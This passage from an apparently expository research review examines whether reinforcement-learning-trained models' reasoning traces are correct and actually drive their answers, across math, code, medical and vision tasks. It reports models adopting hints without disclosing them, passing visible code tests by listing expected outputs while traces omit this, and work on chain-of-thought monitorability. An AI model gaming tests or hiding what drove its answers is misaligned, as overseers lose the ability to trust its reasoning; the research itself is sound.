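Chen and colleagues suspect that the network represents the unlearnable questions badly. As evidence, they calculated how training on correct rollouts for each question would change the weights. The changes for unlearnable questions had little in common with those for other questions, even new problems that GPT-5 wrote to have the same solution strategy. With much longer training, the reward on some unlearnable questions rose sharply while accuracy on the validation problems fell, which looks more like memorization than better reasoning.

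### Changes of strategy within a trace

Reasoning could also become more correct if the model learned to notice a failing approach and switch to another. DeepSeek highlighted a passage in which R1-Zero writes "Wait" and re-evaluates its solution. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how often such changes occur and whether they help. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models directly with GRPO on three tasks: cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a car. They sampled more than a million traces in total, at intervals of 50 training steps.

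A trace contains a shift if the model abandons its strategy for a qualitatively different one. A filter first checked each trace for verbal cues such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o then judged the trace against fixed criteria. Unclear cases counted as having no shift. On mathematics, GPT-4o's agreement with the majority of human judges was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

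Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces:

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

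They count a shift in strategy as an "Aha!" moment only if earlier checkpoints nearly always failed the problem and seldom shifted strategy, and if the current checkpoint's traces with a shift are correct more often than its traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples met this definition.

In the paper's headline comparison, the smallest model's accuracy, pooled across tasks, is 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This is misleading, because more than 80% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves. In the more useful mathematics results, comparing traces for the same problem reduces the gap from about 18 points to 8, so more than half of it arises because shifts are more common on problems that are harder for the model. The remaining 8 points don't prove that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going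 badly and might have failed anyway.

Complete changes of strategy became neither more frequent nor more helpful during GRPO. But the 1.5B model's mathematics accuracy rose only from 31% to 35%, so better self-correction could have explained only a small improvement. In Gandhi's Countdown experiments, backtracking rose with accuracy, but Countdown depends more on backtracking than the mathematics problems do, and Gandhi's measure included cases without a complete change of strategy.

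d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and again found few shifts, but this result is doubtful. They give the frequency as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. R1 also scored only about 53%, while DeepSeek reported 97.3%, so the test probably cut off or misread many of its responses.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so on its own. When the researchers queried the 1.5B model again and told it to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The model could evidently benefit from reconsidering, but GRPO had not taught it when to do so.

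### Plans, knowledge and subproblems

Another way to study reasoning is to give the model part of a solution and see how its accuracy changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called SPARKLE. For each of 2,564 mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 wrote a plan, a list of relevant facts and theorems, and a series of smaller questions leading to the solution. Graduate students then checked the material.

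GRPO training on 40,000 problems, without SFT, raised the average accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks from 35.2% to 65.0%. A second stage of GRPO, which used the hardest problems and included part of the solution in some prompts, raised the average to 67.0%.

Adding the relevant facts lowered the base model's accuracy by 5.4 points on average but raised the two trained models' accuracy by 4.3 and 4.2 points. Plans lowered the base model's accuracy on every benchmark except GSM8K, whereas the trained models mostly stayed level or improved slightly. The exception was AIME 2024, where a plan reduced the second-stage model's accuracy from 50.4% to 47.9%. Wang and colleagues infer that the trained models do better with their own strategies, but this drop amounts to less than one of the benchmark's 30 problems.

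The result for facts is more convincing, though it may not be specifically about knowledge. The base model scored 42.5% on GSM8K and training raised this to 91.8%, so much of its initial difficulty was probably in following the task and stating an answer. A model with that difficulty could easily do worse with any longer prompt. The trained models may be better at handling extra text, which would help them use supplied facts without making their own reasoning more valid.

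The test with smaller questions comes closest to checking the steps. A model passes only if it answers every question in the series, and before each one it sees the previous questions with their answers. On AIME 2024, the results were:

| Model | Solves the whole problem | Answers every smaller question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| After both stages | 50.4% | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize how far the second column remains behind the first, but the second column also grew faster, about fivefold compared with threefold. A model can score low here even if its own solutions were correct, because it may have used a different method that never required those intermediate results. Also, a model that gets each of five questions right 80% of the time would get all five right only about a third of the time.

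### When SFT removes the reasoning

None of these experiments included SFT on the task before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared three instruction-tuned models before further training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by GRPO. The models read radiology reports, listed which of 13 conditions each report mentioned, and gave their reasons.

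The SFT stage used 2,000 reports with labels from GPT-4o, and the reasoning field in every target text was empty. GRPO then used the same reports, with a reward that was 80% accuracy and 20% format. The format score was zero if the reasoning field was empty or just repeated the list of diseases. This was not a pure outcome reward, because part of it depended on the model writing some reasoning, but the reward did not measure whether that reasoning was correct.

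The main measure of reasoning is recall, the share of the diseases actually present that the reasoning mentions. If a report describes an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and the reasoning discusses only the fluid, recall is 0.5. F1 measures the accuracy of the disease list itself, combining how many of the listed diseases are right with how many of the right ones the model lists. On 100 reports from the MIMIC collection, the results were:

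| Model | Measure | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning recall | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | F1 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reasoning recall | 0.435 | 0.456 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | F1 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3 | Reasoning recall | 0.400 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Phi-3 | F1 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

SFT taught Llama to copy its training examples, which left the reasoning field empty and went straight to the answer. Wei and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that new training destroys an earlier ability. SFT may instead have taught a habit that suppressed the ability, since GRPO restored much of the reasoning without using any example traces as training targets. The GRPO prompt contained one worked example with the reasoning filled in, which may have helped Llama start writing in the reasoning field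 again. Once a few responses included reasoning, the format reward could make them more common.

Phi-3 and Qwen continued to write reasoning after SFT, probably because the test prompt contained the same worked example and they followed it despite their training. Phi-3's recall rose, perhaps because SFT taught it which conditions to look for. Phi-3 already wrote reasoning before GRPO, so the format reward created little pressure to change. Its disease lists still improved from 0.63 to 0.71 while recall stayed the same, so better answers don't require reasoning that mentions more of the right diseases.

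Recall is a weak measure of correctness because it counts mentions, so the statement that a patient has no pneumonia could count as a mention of pneumonia. The original, untrained model also wrote the final explanation by summarizing five responses. GPT-4o both provided the training labels and graded the reasoning, but the results were similar overall when Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated the grading, with Llama scoring 0.212, 0.000 and 0.716.

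Two radiologists compared explanations a model wrote before and after GRPO training for 50 reports, without knowing which was which. One preferred the later version in 30 cases and the earlier one in 17, and the other preferred the later version in 18 and the earlier one in 11. Both differences favor GRPO, but neither is statistically significant on its own.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing GRPO with a second round of SFT, on 200 reports for which GPT-4o had written out the reasoning. On the MIMIC reports, all three models had higher recall after the second round of SFT (0.746 to 0.763) than after GRPO, but their disease lists were less accurate. On the other two collections, recall was also usually higher after the second round of SFT, and neither method was consistently better at listing the diseases.

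## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Even a correct trace may have no influence on the answer, and only an intervention can show whether it does. Experimenters mainly use three tests. The first is to cut the trace short. In the bakery problem, the experimenter could stop the model after "4 × 12 = 48" and make it answer at once. If its confidence in 18 is already as high as it would be after the full trace, the remaining steps made no difference. The second is to replace part of the trace with an error, such as "48 − 30 = 28", or the whole trace with one for a different problem or with meaningless filler. The third, the hint test, changes the question instead, for example by adding a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 22. If the model then answers 22 and its trace never mentions the professor, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

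### Two measures

Yu and colleagues based a measure called causal importance on the first of these tests. They cut a trace of T tokens after every token in turn and compute

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability the model assigns to its answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence used earlier to compare next-token probabilities, applied here to the choice between this answer and any other.

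Suppose the probability of "18" is 0.1 at the start of the trace and 0.9 at the end. The divergence between the two is 0.37. If the jump comes after 80% of the tokens, causal importance is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. If it comes after 10% of them, causal importance is 0.04. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, causal importance is zero.

A value near zero can therefore mean either that the answer is settled before the model writes anything, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret it, or that the model works out the answer in the first few lines and uses the rest of the trace to check it.

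The other measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the trace to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. "4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 =" would pass, because anyone can finish the subtraction. "Multiply the trays by the rolls, then take off the rolls sold" would fail, because the numbers are only in the question. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing. The choice of judge seems to matter little, since the changes during training were almost the same when GPT-4.1-mini replaced GPT-4o-mini.

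### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model that had not had SFT on reasoning traces. They chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. They trained a separate model on each task with GRPO and 20,000 examples.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks with higher values before training tended to have higher values afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

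One decline occurred on a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, where accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans without any intermediate grids. Another occurred on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, where one model's trace ended up as just the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions in its prompt. In a geometry task, by contrast, the model began to write out slopes and line equations, and both measures rose.

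Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, larger gains in accuracy tended to go with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation between accuracy gains and causal importance was too weak to distinguish from chance.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, most tasks ended with low causal importance and low sufficiency. Qwen2.5-7B also had tasks with causal importance near zero, but its sufficiency generally improved.

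To test whether the traces contributed anything, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the models that wrote traces. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that wrote traces led by 18 points. So although each measure is crude on its own, together they identify tasks on which writing a trace helps.

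### Why harder tasks differ

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) offers a simple explanation for much of this pattern: the answer depends on the trace when the problem is too hard for that particular model to solve easily without it. Researchers altered one step in a trace by a Gemma model, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. On easy grade-school problems, changes to the wording carried through to the answer only 6.5% of the time. On harder multi-step arithmetic, changes to the numbers carried through 64.5% of the time. The kind of alteration also differed between these two cases, but in a statistical breakdown of 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for only 0.8%.

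If that holds during training too, reinforcement learning has two opposing effects on how much the answer depends on the trace. The answer should depend on it less as the task becomes easier for the model, but more if the model improves by learning to write out the necessary steps. A gain of 50 points on a puzzle the model could hardly ever solve without writing out the steps probably comes from learning to write them.

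Results on difficult mathematics fit this account. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The gain in accuracy was 45 points, so 50 points is not a sharp threshold. The declines on ReasoningGym shouldn't be taken as typical of competition mathematics, where most of the debate about reinforcement learning has taken place.

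### A few expert traces before training

The experiment closest to the usual two-stage pipeline used eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Yu and colleagues collected step-by-step solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and ran SFT on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of them. They trained the model only on the text of the trace, leaving out the answer, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The approximate values at the end were:

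| Expert traces in SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

During reinforcement learning, both measures fell in models without prior SFT and rose in models with it, although the tasks and the outcome reward were the same. Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50–63% after SFT on the larger sets of traces.

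The direction of the change therefore depended on the starting model, probably because the model without SFT hardly ever wrote a usable solution to these puzzles. Its correct answers would then have come from guessing or pattern recognition and been unrelated to its traces. After SFT, some rollouts contained steps that led to the answer, and GRPO could make such steps more common. A handful of examples was enough to have an effect, as in Misra's experiments with word problems. But all the examples came from a strong model, so it is unclear whether the steps had to be correct or any detailed layout would have worked.

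### Rewarding dependence directly

Yu and colleagues also left out the SFT and added one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + causal importance

or the same with sufficiency in place of causal importance. This is no longer a pure outcome reward. To save computation, they estimated causal importance from ten cutting points instead of every token.

Each addition raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model can therefore earn the outcome reward equally well whether or not its answers depend on its traces, so the reward can't be relied on to favor either kind of model. On tasks where the starting model hardly ever succeeded, the additions didn't reliably improve accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the problem.

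A model could in principle earn these rewards without reasoning any better. It could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into the trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of the measure that removes restatements of the question, and scores on it still improved. Causal importance has a similar weakness. It is highest when the decisive step comes last, so a model could raise it just by delaying that step.

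### Exchanging traces between models

Training can help by improving the trace or by improving how the model uses it, and neither measure separates the two. Li and colleagues separated them by swapping traces between a model before reinforcement learning and the same model after it. The task was to judge image quality. The model describes faults in a picture, such as blur or noise, and then gives a score, and the reward depends on how close that score is to the average rating from human viewers. They used GRPO to train the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an instruction-tuned vision-language model.

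The table gives results for KADID-10k, a set of artificially degraded images. Each figure is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings. It is 1 if the two put the images in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model that gives the score | Model that wrote the trace | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Starting | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| Starting | Trained | 0.876 | 0.792 |
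| Trained | Starting | 0.879 | 0.659 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.893 | 0.819 |

This directly tests the trace factor and the answer factor. At 7B, the starting model achieved 94% of the total gain when given the trained model's traces, and the trained model achieved 95% of it when given the starting model's traces. The effects of improved traces and improved scoring overlap almost completely, so either is enough for nearly all of the gain. At 32B, improved traces alone produced 89% of the gain and improved scoring alone produced only 34%, so most of the larger model's gain still depended on its improved traces.

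That rules out the simplest version of the bypass position, in which the trace is only a by-product. The trained model's traces contain information that helps the starting model score the image. They may not contain better reasoning, though, because a trace may state or strongly suggest a score that the starting model just copies.

The gain was more than a reduction in random error. Li and colleagues drew 512 complete sets of scores from each model, and the starting model's best set was worse than a typical set from the trained model. When they averaged the starting model's scores for each image, it matched the trained model on some kinds of images not used in training, but not on the kinds that were used.

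### Following a trace without needing it

Li and colleagues then replaced each trace with filler of the same length or with a trace the same model had written for another image, chosen at random. The last two columns show how well the scores matched the human ratings of the image in view and of the image the trace described.

| Model | Own trace | Filler | Wrong trace, image in view | Wrong trace, image described |
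|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, 7B | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| Trained, 7B | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| Starting, 32B | 0.576 | 0.593 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| Trained, 32B | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

When given a wrong trace, the starting models scored the image that the trace described and practically ignored the actual image. After training, the 7B model relied mainly on the actual image, while the 32B model still relied more on the trace. When the 7B model was instead rewarded for putting pairs of images in the right order, the wrong trace barely affected it, lowering its correlation only from 0.931 to 0.920.

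A wrong trace ruined the starting models' scores while filler did no harm, probably because filler makes no claim about the image. Suppose an image deserves a score of 4 and the trace describes a blurred picture that deserves 1.5. A model that gives the trace 90% of the weight would score the image 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.75, and one that gives it 20% would score it 3.5. With filler, both models would score it about 4, because the trace doesn't imply a different score.

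A model can therefore follow a trace it does not need. The starting models scored slightly better without their traces, but followed almost any trace they were given. Measuring how far a model follows its written trace requires a trace that points to a different answer, because removing or shortening the trace only measures whether the model needs it. A model whose trace has low causal importance in Yu's experiments could still follow a misleading one.

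The trained 7B model still used the trace to some extent. When it was given the trace for a different image, 85% of its scores moved toward that image's quality, compared with 71% for the starting model, though the trained model's scores evidently moved less.

Two other tests in the study are less informative. Shuffling the words of a trace had almost no effect on any model, but words such as "blurry" and "noisy" indicate an image's quality in any order. Li and colleagues also shifted the activations at the trace's last token in the direction associated with higher or lower quality. The scores hardly changed in either the starting models or the trained ones, even though wrong traces had badly misled the starting models. The text must therefore influence the score through a mechanism that this test did not affect.

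### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can use hints to test whether a trace omits something that affected the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that this omission grew during training. They trained Gemma3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

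Accuracy leveled off at about 75%, as expected if the model had learned to copy the guess. When the guess was wrong, the model adopted it increasingly often during training, but the share of traces containing the guessed number stayed low. When the model copied a guess, its trace apparently often did not contain the answer it gave. Jia and colleagues then altered the number in either the question or the trace. Over the course of training, the answer became more sensitive to the question and less sensitive to the trace.

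The same happened with code. Instruction-tuned Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded based on a set of visible tests. They learned to pass by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. By the end, the 4B model's programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and its traces almost never contained the list of outputs.

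In both cases the reward favored the shortcut. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, and at intervals during training they tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. More surprisingly, among the responses that followed the hint, the share that acknowledged it fell as training progressed. The reward had not favored concealing hints, because the training problems contained none. One possible explanation is that training made the traces resemble clean solutions, which don't mention hints. The comparison is imperfect because the set of problems on which the model followed the hint may have changed during training.

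Models seem able to improve at mathematics without this decline. Jia and colleagues tried a variant of GRPO in which only the tokens in the trace contribute to the weight updates. Accuracy without hints was the same as with ordinary GRPO, and the model followed wrong hints about as often. But about 90% of the responses that followed a wrong hint contained the hinted value in the trace.

### Results after SFT on long traces

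All of those models were instruction-tuned and had no SFT on long reasoning traces. The two-stage pipeline gave more mixed results in Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They applied GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, both already fine-tuned on long traces, with rewards for correctness and format. Another language model read the traces and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is

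share of influenced responses it detects × share of other responses it clears

If the judge detects 70% of the influenced responses and correctly clears 80% of the rest, the score is 0.56.

Xiong and colleagues wanted to check a pattern that they attribute to earlier work, including Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to that work, traces become more revealing early in reinforcement learning, and then the improvement stalls or reverses. Averaged over the two models, the changes were:

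| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following precise instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four combined | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The pattern roughly holds, but the early gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Training on science even made Qwen3-4B's traces less revealing on science and code questions.

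Better scores on the hint test don't necessarily mean that the answer depends more on the trace. Xiong and colleagues found higher scores at checkpoints where the network attended more to the question, and lower scores where the answer tokens attended more to the trace. They conclude that stronger reliance on the trace does not drive the improvement. But attention is only an indirect sign of influence, and the results of their own intervention partly conflict with that claim. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on the hint test usually did well on this test too. In the smaller model, the two tests agreed in mathematics but much less consistently elsewhere.

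Xiong and colleagues also found that models disclose hints in their traces less often on harder questions. This and the finding that the trace matters more on harder tasks can both be true, because a hint lets the model bypass the difficulty. A model may need its trace to solve a hard problem without help, yet adopt a hint without mentioning it when one is available.

### What a missing hint proves

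An answer can depend on the written reasoning even when that reasoning never mentions a hint that influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes traces that don't mention the hint but change because of it. In one, the model reinterprets "electrical path" as a physical path that has to be kept clear, which makes the hinted option look right. In others, it introduces a false statement that supports the hinted answer. The hint then affects the answer through the trace. A reader who checks whether the trace mentions the hint would count it as unfaithful, although the answer may depend on it completely.

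A model can also acknowledge hints more often than another model while its answers depend less on its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues compared two released models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet when they blocked each model's access to its written reasoning, Qwen's answers changed less than DeepSeek's. They take this as a flaw in the blocking test. The two tests may also measure different properties, since a model can report a hint honestly without needing the report to answer.

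Whether a model follows hints depends on what training rewarded. Li and colleagues added preliminary ratings as hints to the prompts of their 7B image model. Before training, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.823 with the human ratings when the hints pointed the right way and −0.315 when they pointed the wrong way. After reinforcement learning with randomly assigned hints, the model ignored them, and the correlations were 0.814 and 0.817. When the hints were right for about 90% of the training images, the model kept following them, and the correlations were 0.878 and −0.011. The length of an irrelevant passage in the prompt also became a cue if it correlated with quality during training.

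### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A model can do without its written reasoning only if it can work out the answer internally, and it seems to gain that ability largely before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how different stages of development affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what that reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

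This suggests that pretraining largely determines which problems a model can solve without writing anything, and that outcome reward can then favor answers that use this ability. The other experiments are consistent with this. The SFT stage may also contribute, since the example traces often come from another model. OpenAI treats the ability to answer without a trace and the ability to control what the trace shows as imperfect indicators. A model with either ability doesn't necessarily use it.

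### The trace during training

Tests that alter a trace show only whether the answer depends on it in the finished model or checkpoint being tested. The trace may have been essential earlier in training. Suppose a model answers a puzzle correctly 2% of the time without a trace and 30% of the time with one. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance of at least one success is about 15% without traces and 94% with them. The traces therefore supply most of the rewards at first, but each reward can also strengthen the model's ability to answer without a trace. After enough training, the model may be able to answer directly. Cutting the trace will then have no effect, even though the model could hardly have learned the task without it.

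Testing whether the traces were needed for learning requires training a second model without them from the beginning, as Yu and colleagues did. On the tasks where both measures ended low, that model did as well on average as the one trained with traces, or slightly better, so the traces were probably not needed for learning on most of those tasks either. But the comparison covers only final accuracy, so traces might still have made learning faster or helped on problems unlike those in training.

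Li and colleagues state that their results concern the use of the trace when the model gives its score, not its role in training. In their filler test, the starting models scored the images slightly better without their traces than with them, so the traces are unlikely to have been the main source of correct scores during training. They could still have helped by making the scores vary. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of rollouts, and a model that describes the same image differently in each rollout will also give it different scores.

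## Reasoning and answers in models that take images

A small model can hardly solve a multi-step word problem without writing out the steps, but many questions about pictures need no written reasoning. For example, a vision-language model can often tell directly from the image which of two objects is nearer to the camera. Its trace can describe the scene wrongly or favor the other object, and the model still gets the reward if its final answer is correct.

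*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade et al., 2026) gives an example from a model trained with GRPO. The model reasons towards "lamp" in its trace but then answers "box", which is correct. GRPO reinforces the argument for the lamp along with the answer.

On spatial questions, reasoning traces seem to add little to accuracy. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five released models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, some after SFT on traces. They filled the reasoning part of the response with a meaningless remark, so the models had to answer at once, and compared the results with ordinary prompting on five benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 comparisons, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one, and the largest loss was 2.25 points. The models' confidence in their answers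 did fall.

Kancheti and colleagues found something similar with the same instruction-tuned model. Across seven spatial benchmarks, the model averaged 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. After SFT on reasoning traces followed by GRPO, it averaged 65.2%, one point higher than the original model answering directly.

Multiple-choice questions, which are common in this field, also reward guesses. Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, gave an instruction-tuned model 2,000 four-option questions about medical images but withheld the images. The model still got 36% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

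Suppose a model picks the right option from the image 70% of the time, regardless of what its reasoning trace says. Correct traces then earn no more reward on average than incorrect ones, so by Wen and colleagues' theorem, GRPO does not make correct traces more common.

### Better answers with less consistent traces

Kancheti and colleagues measured trace-answer consistency during reinforcement learning. They first ran SFT on about 45,000 reasoning traces generated by a larger model, then GRPO with a reward that was half accuracy and half format. Over 1,000 GRPO steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose trace did not support the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%, as judged by GPT-5.4. That share reached 57.1% on MindCube, one of the benchmarks that require several steps of spatial reasoning.

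Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a smaller decline in consistency. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that another group had fine-tuned on 165,000 reasoning traces. They then trained it with GRPO on 9,200 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, with a small bonus for correct answers of moderate length. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but fell from 61.3% to 60.8% on MMVU, a video benchmark. The MMVU result shows that consistency can decline without any gain in accuracy.

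*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge et al., 2025) applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The model takes a video filmed from a person's viewpoint and chooses that person's next action from several options. GRPO on 6,000 questions raised accuracy in familiar kitchens from 38.4% to 52.3%, while SFT on reasoning traces reached 46.2%. In one example, the model recommends moving a golf ball to the tee in its reasoning trace but answers that the next action is to hit the ball.

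| Study | Test | Consistent before GRPO | Consistent after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kancheti and colleagues | Seven spatial benchmarks | 92.6% | 73.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Next action in videos | not reported | 57.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a loss of coherence, but they give no figure for the starting model, so the size of any loss is unknown. Their judge, GPT-4.1, also assessed whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer. A trace can fail that test just by being incomplete, so the 57.9% is probably not comparable with the other figures.

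Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO, without first doing SFT on traces, using about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. At checkpoints throughout training, they measured the share of responses that had both a correct answer and a trace leading to it. This share generally fell while accuracy rose.

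This result is stronger than a fall in consistency alone. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while the share of responses with a right answer and a matching trace falls from 55% to 50%, the share with a right answer and a trace that doesn't match it rises from 5% to 20%. Adding 2,100 geometry problems, for which written steps should matter more, improved accuracy but did not stop the decline.

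### How far to trust these measurements

Zhao and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen3-32B, against two other language models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All three gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. Agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance, was 0.78 to 0.90. The responses came from the five released models, not the training checkpoints, but the task was the same.

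Checking whether a trace's conclusion matches the answer is also much easier than checking a mathematical proof. In the test of CoT-Pass@k, the verdicts of the judges that missed planted errors did depend on whether the trace and answer agreed, which is what matters here.

Human checks are scarce. Huang and colleagues had experts assess 50 responses per benchmark, and consistency fell from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU. These drops fit the main result, but they amount to only three and two responses, so they could easily be due to chance.

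Variation between training runs may be a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that results sometimes varied more between runs that differed only in random seed than between runs with different training data. A difference of one or two points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence, and many of the differences reported in this literature are that small. The rise in mismatches from 7.4% to 26.1% is much less likely to be due to the seed.

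### Right traces with wrong answers

Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer can be more common than the reverse mismatch in the lamp example, which suggests that models gain accuracy by ignoring bad traces. Huang and colleagues sorted the MMVU responses of Video-R1-7B, a released model trained with SFT and then GRPO. In 18.4% of responses the reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong, while in only 2.5% the reasoning was wrong but the answer was correct.

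Video-R1-7B scores 62.9% on MMVU, so about half of its wrong answers came after correct reasoning. In this model, mismatches between the reasoning and the answer reduce accuracy far more than they increase it. Huang and colleagues don't report these counts for the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the problem GRPO caused. GRPO can make it worse by penalizing correct reasoning when the final answer is wrong.

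One cause may be the option letters. Huang and colleagues kept each trace, shuffled the options and had the model answer again. After SFT, the model gave the same answer as before on only 31.4% of MMVU questions. Many SFT traces end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", and the model apparently copied the letter even when C stood for a different answer after the shuffle. After GRPO, the figure rose to 49.8%, and it also rose on two other video benchmarks.

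This looks like an improvement, but the model may have learned either to use the trace's content instead of its final letter or to answer from the video. Shuffling the options would make no difference in either case. Swapping in a trace from a different video, as in the image-quality experiments, would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a related intervention, Zhao and colleagues started the trace with a false statement and let the model continue. The released models that kept the highest accuracy also had the most mismatches between reasoning and answer, because they often continued the false reasoning and then gave the right answer anyway. For SpaceR, one of these models, the probability it gave the correct option under normal prompting predicted very well whether it would withstand the false start (AUROC 0.945). The AUROC was 0.637 for Vision-R1, which more often followed the false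 reasoning to a wrong answer.

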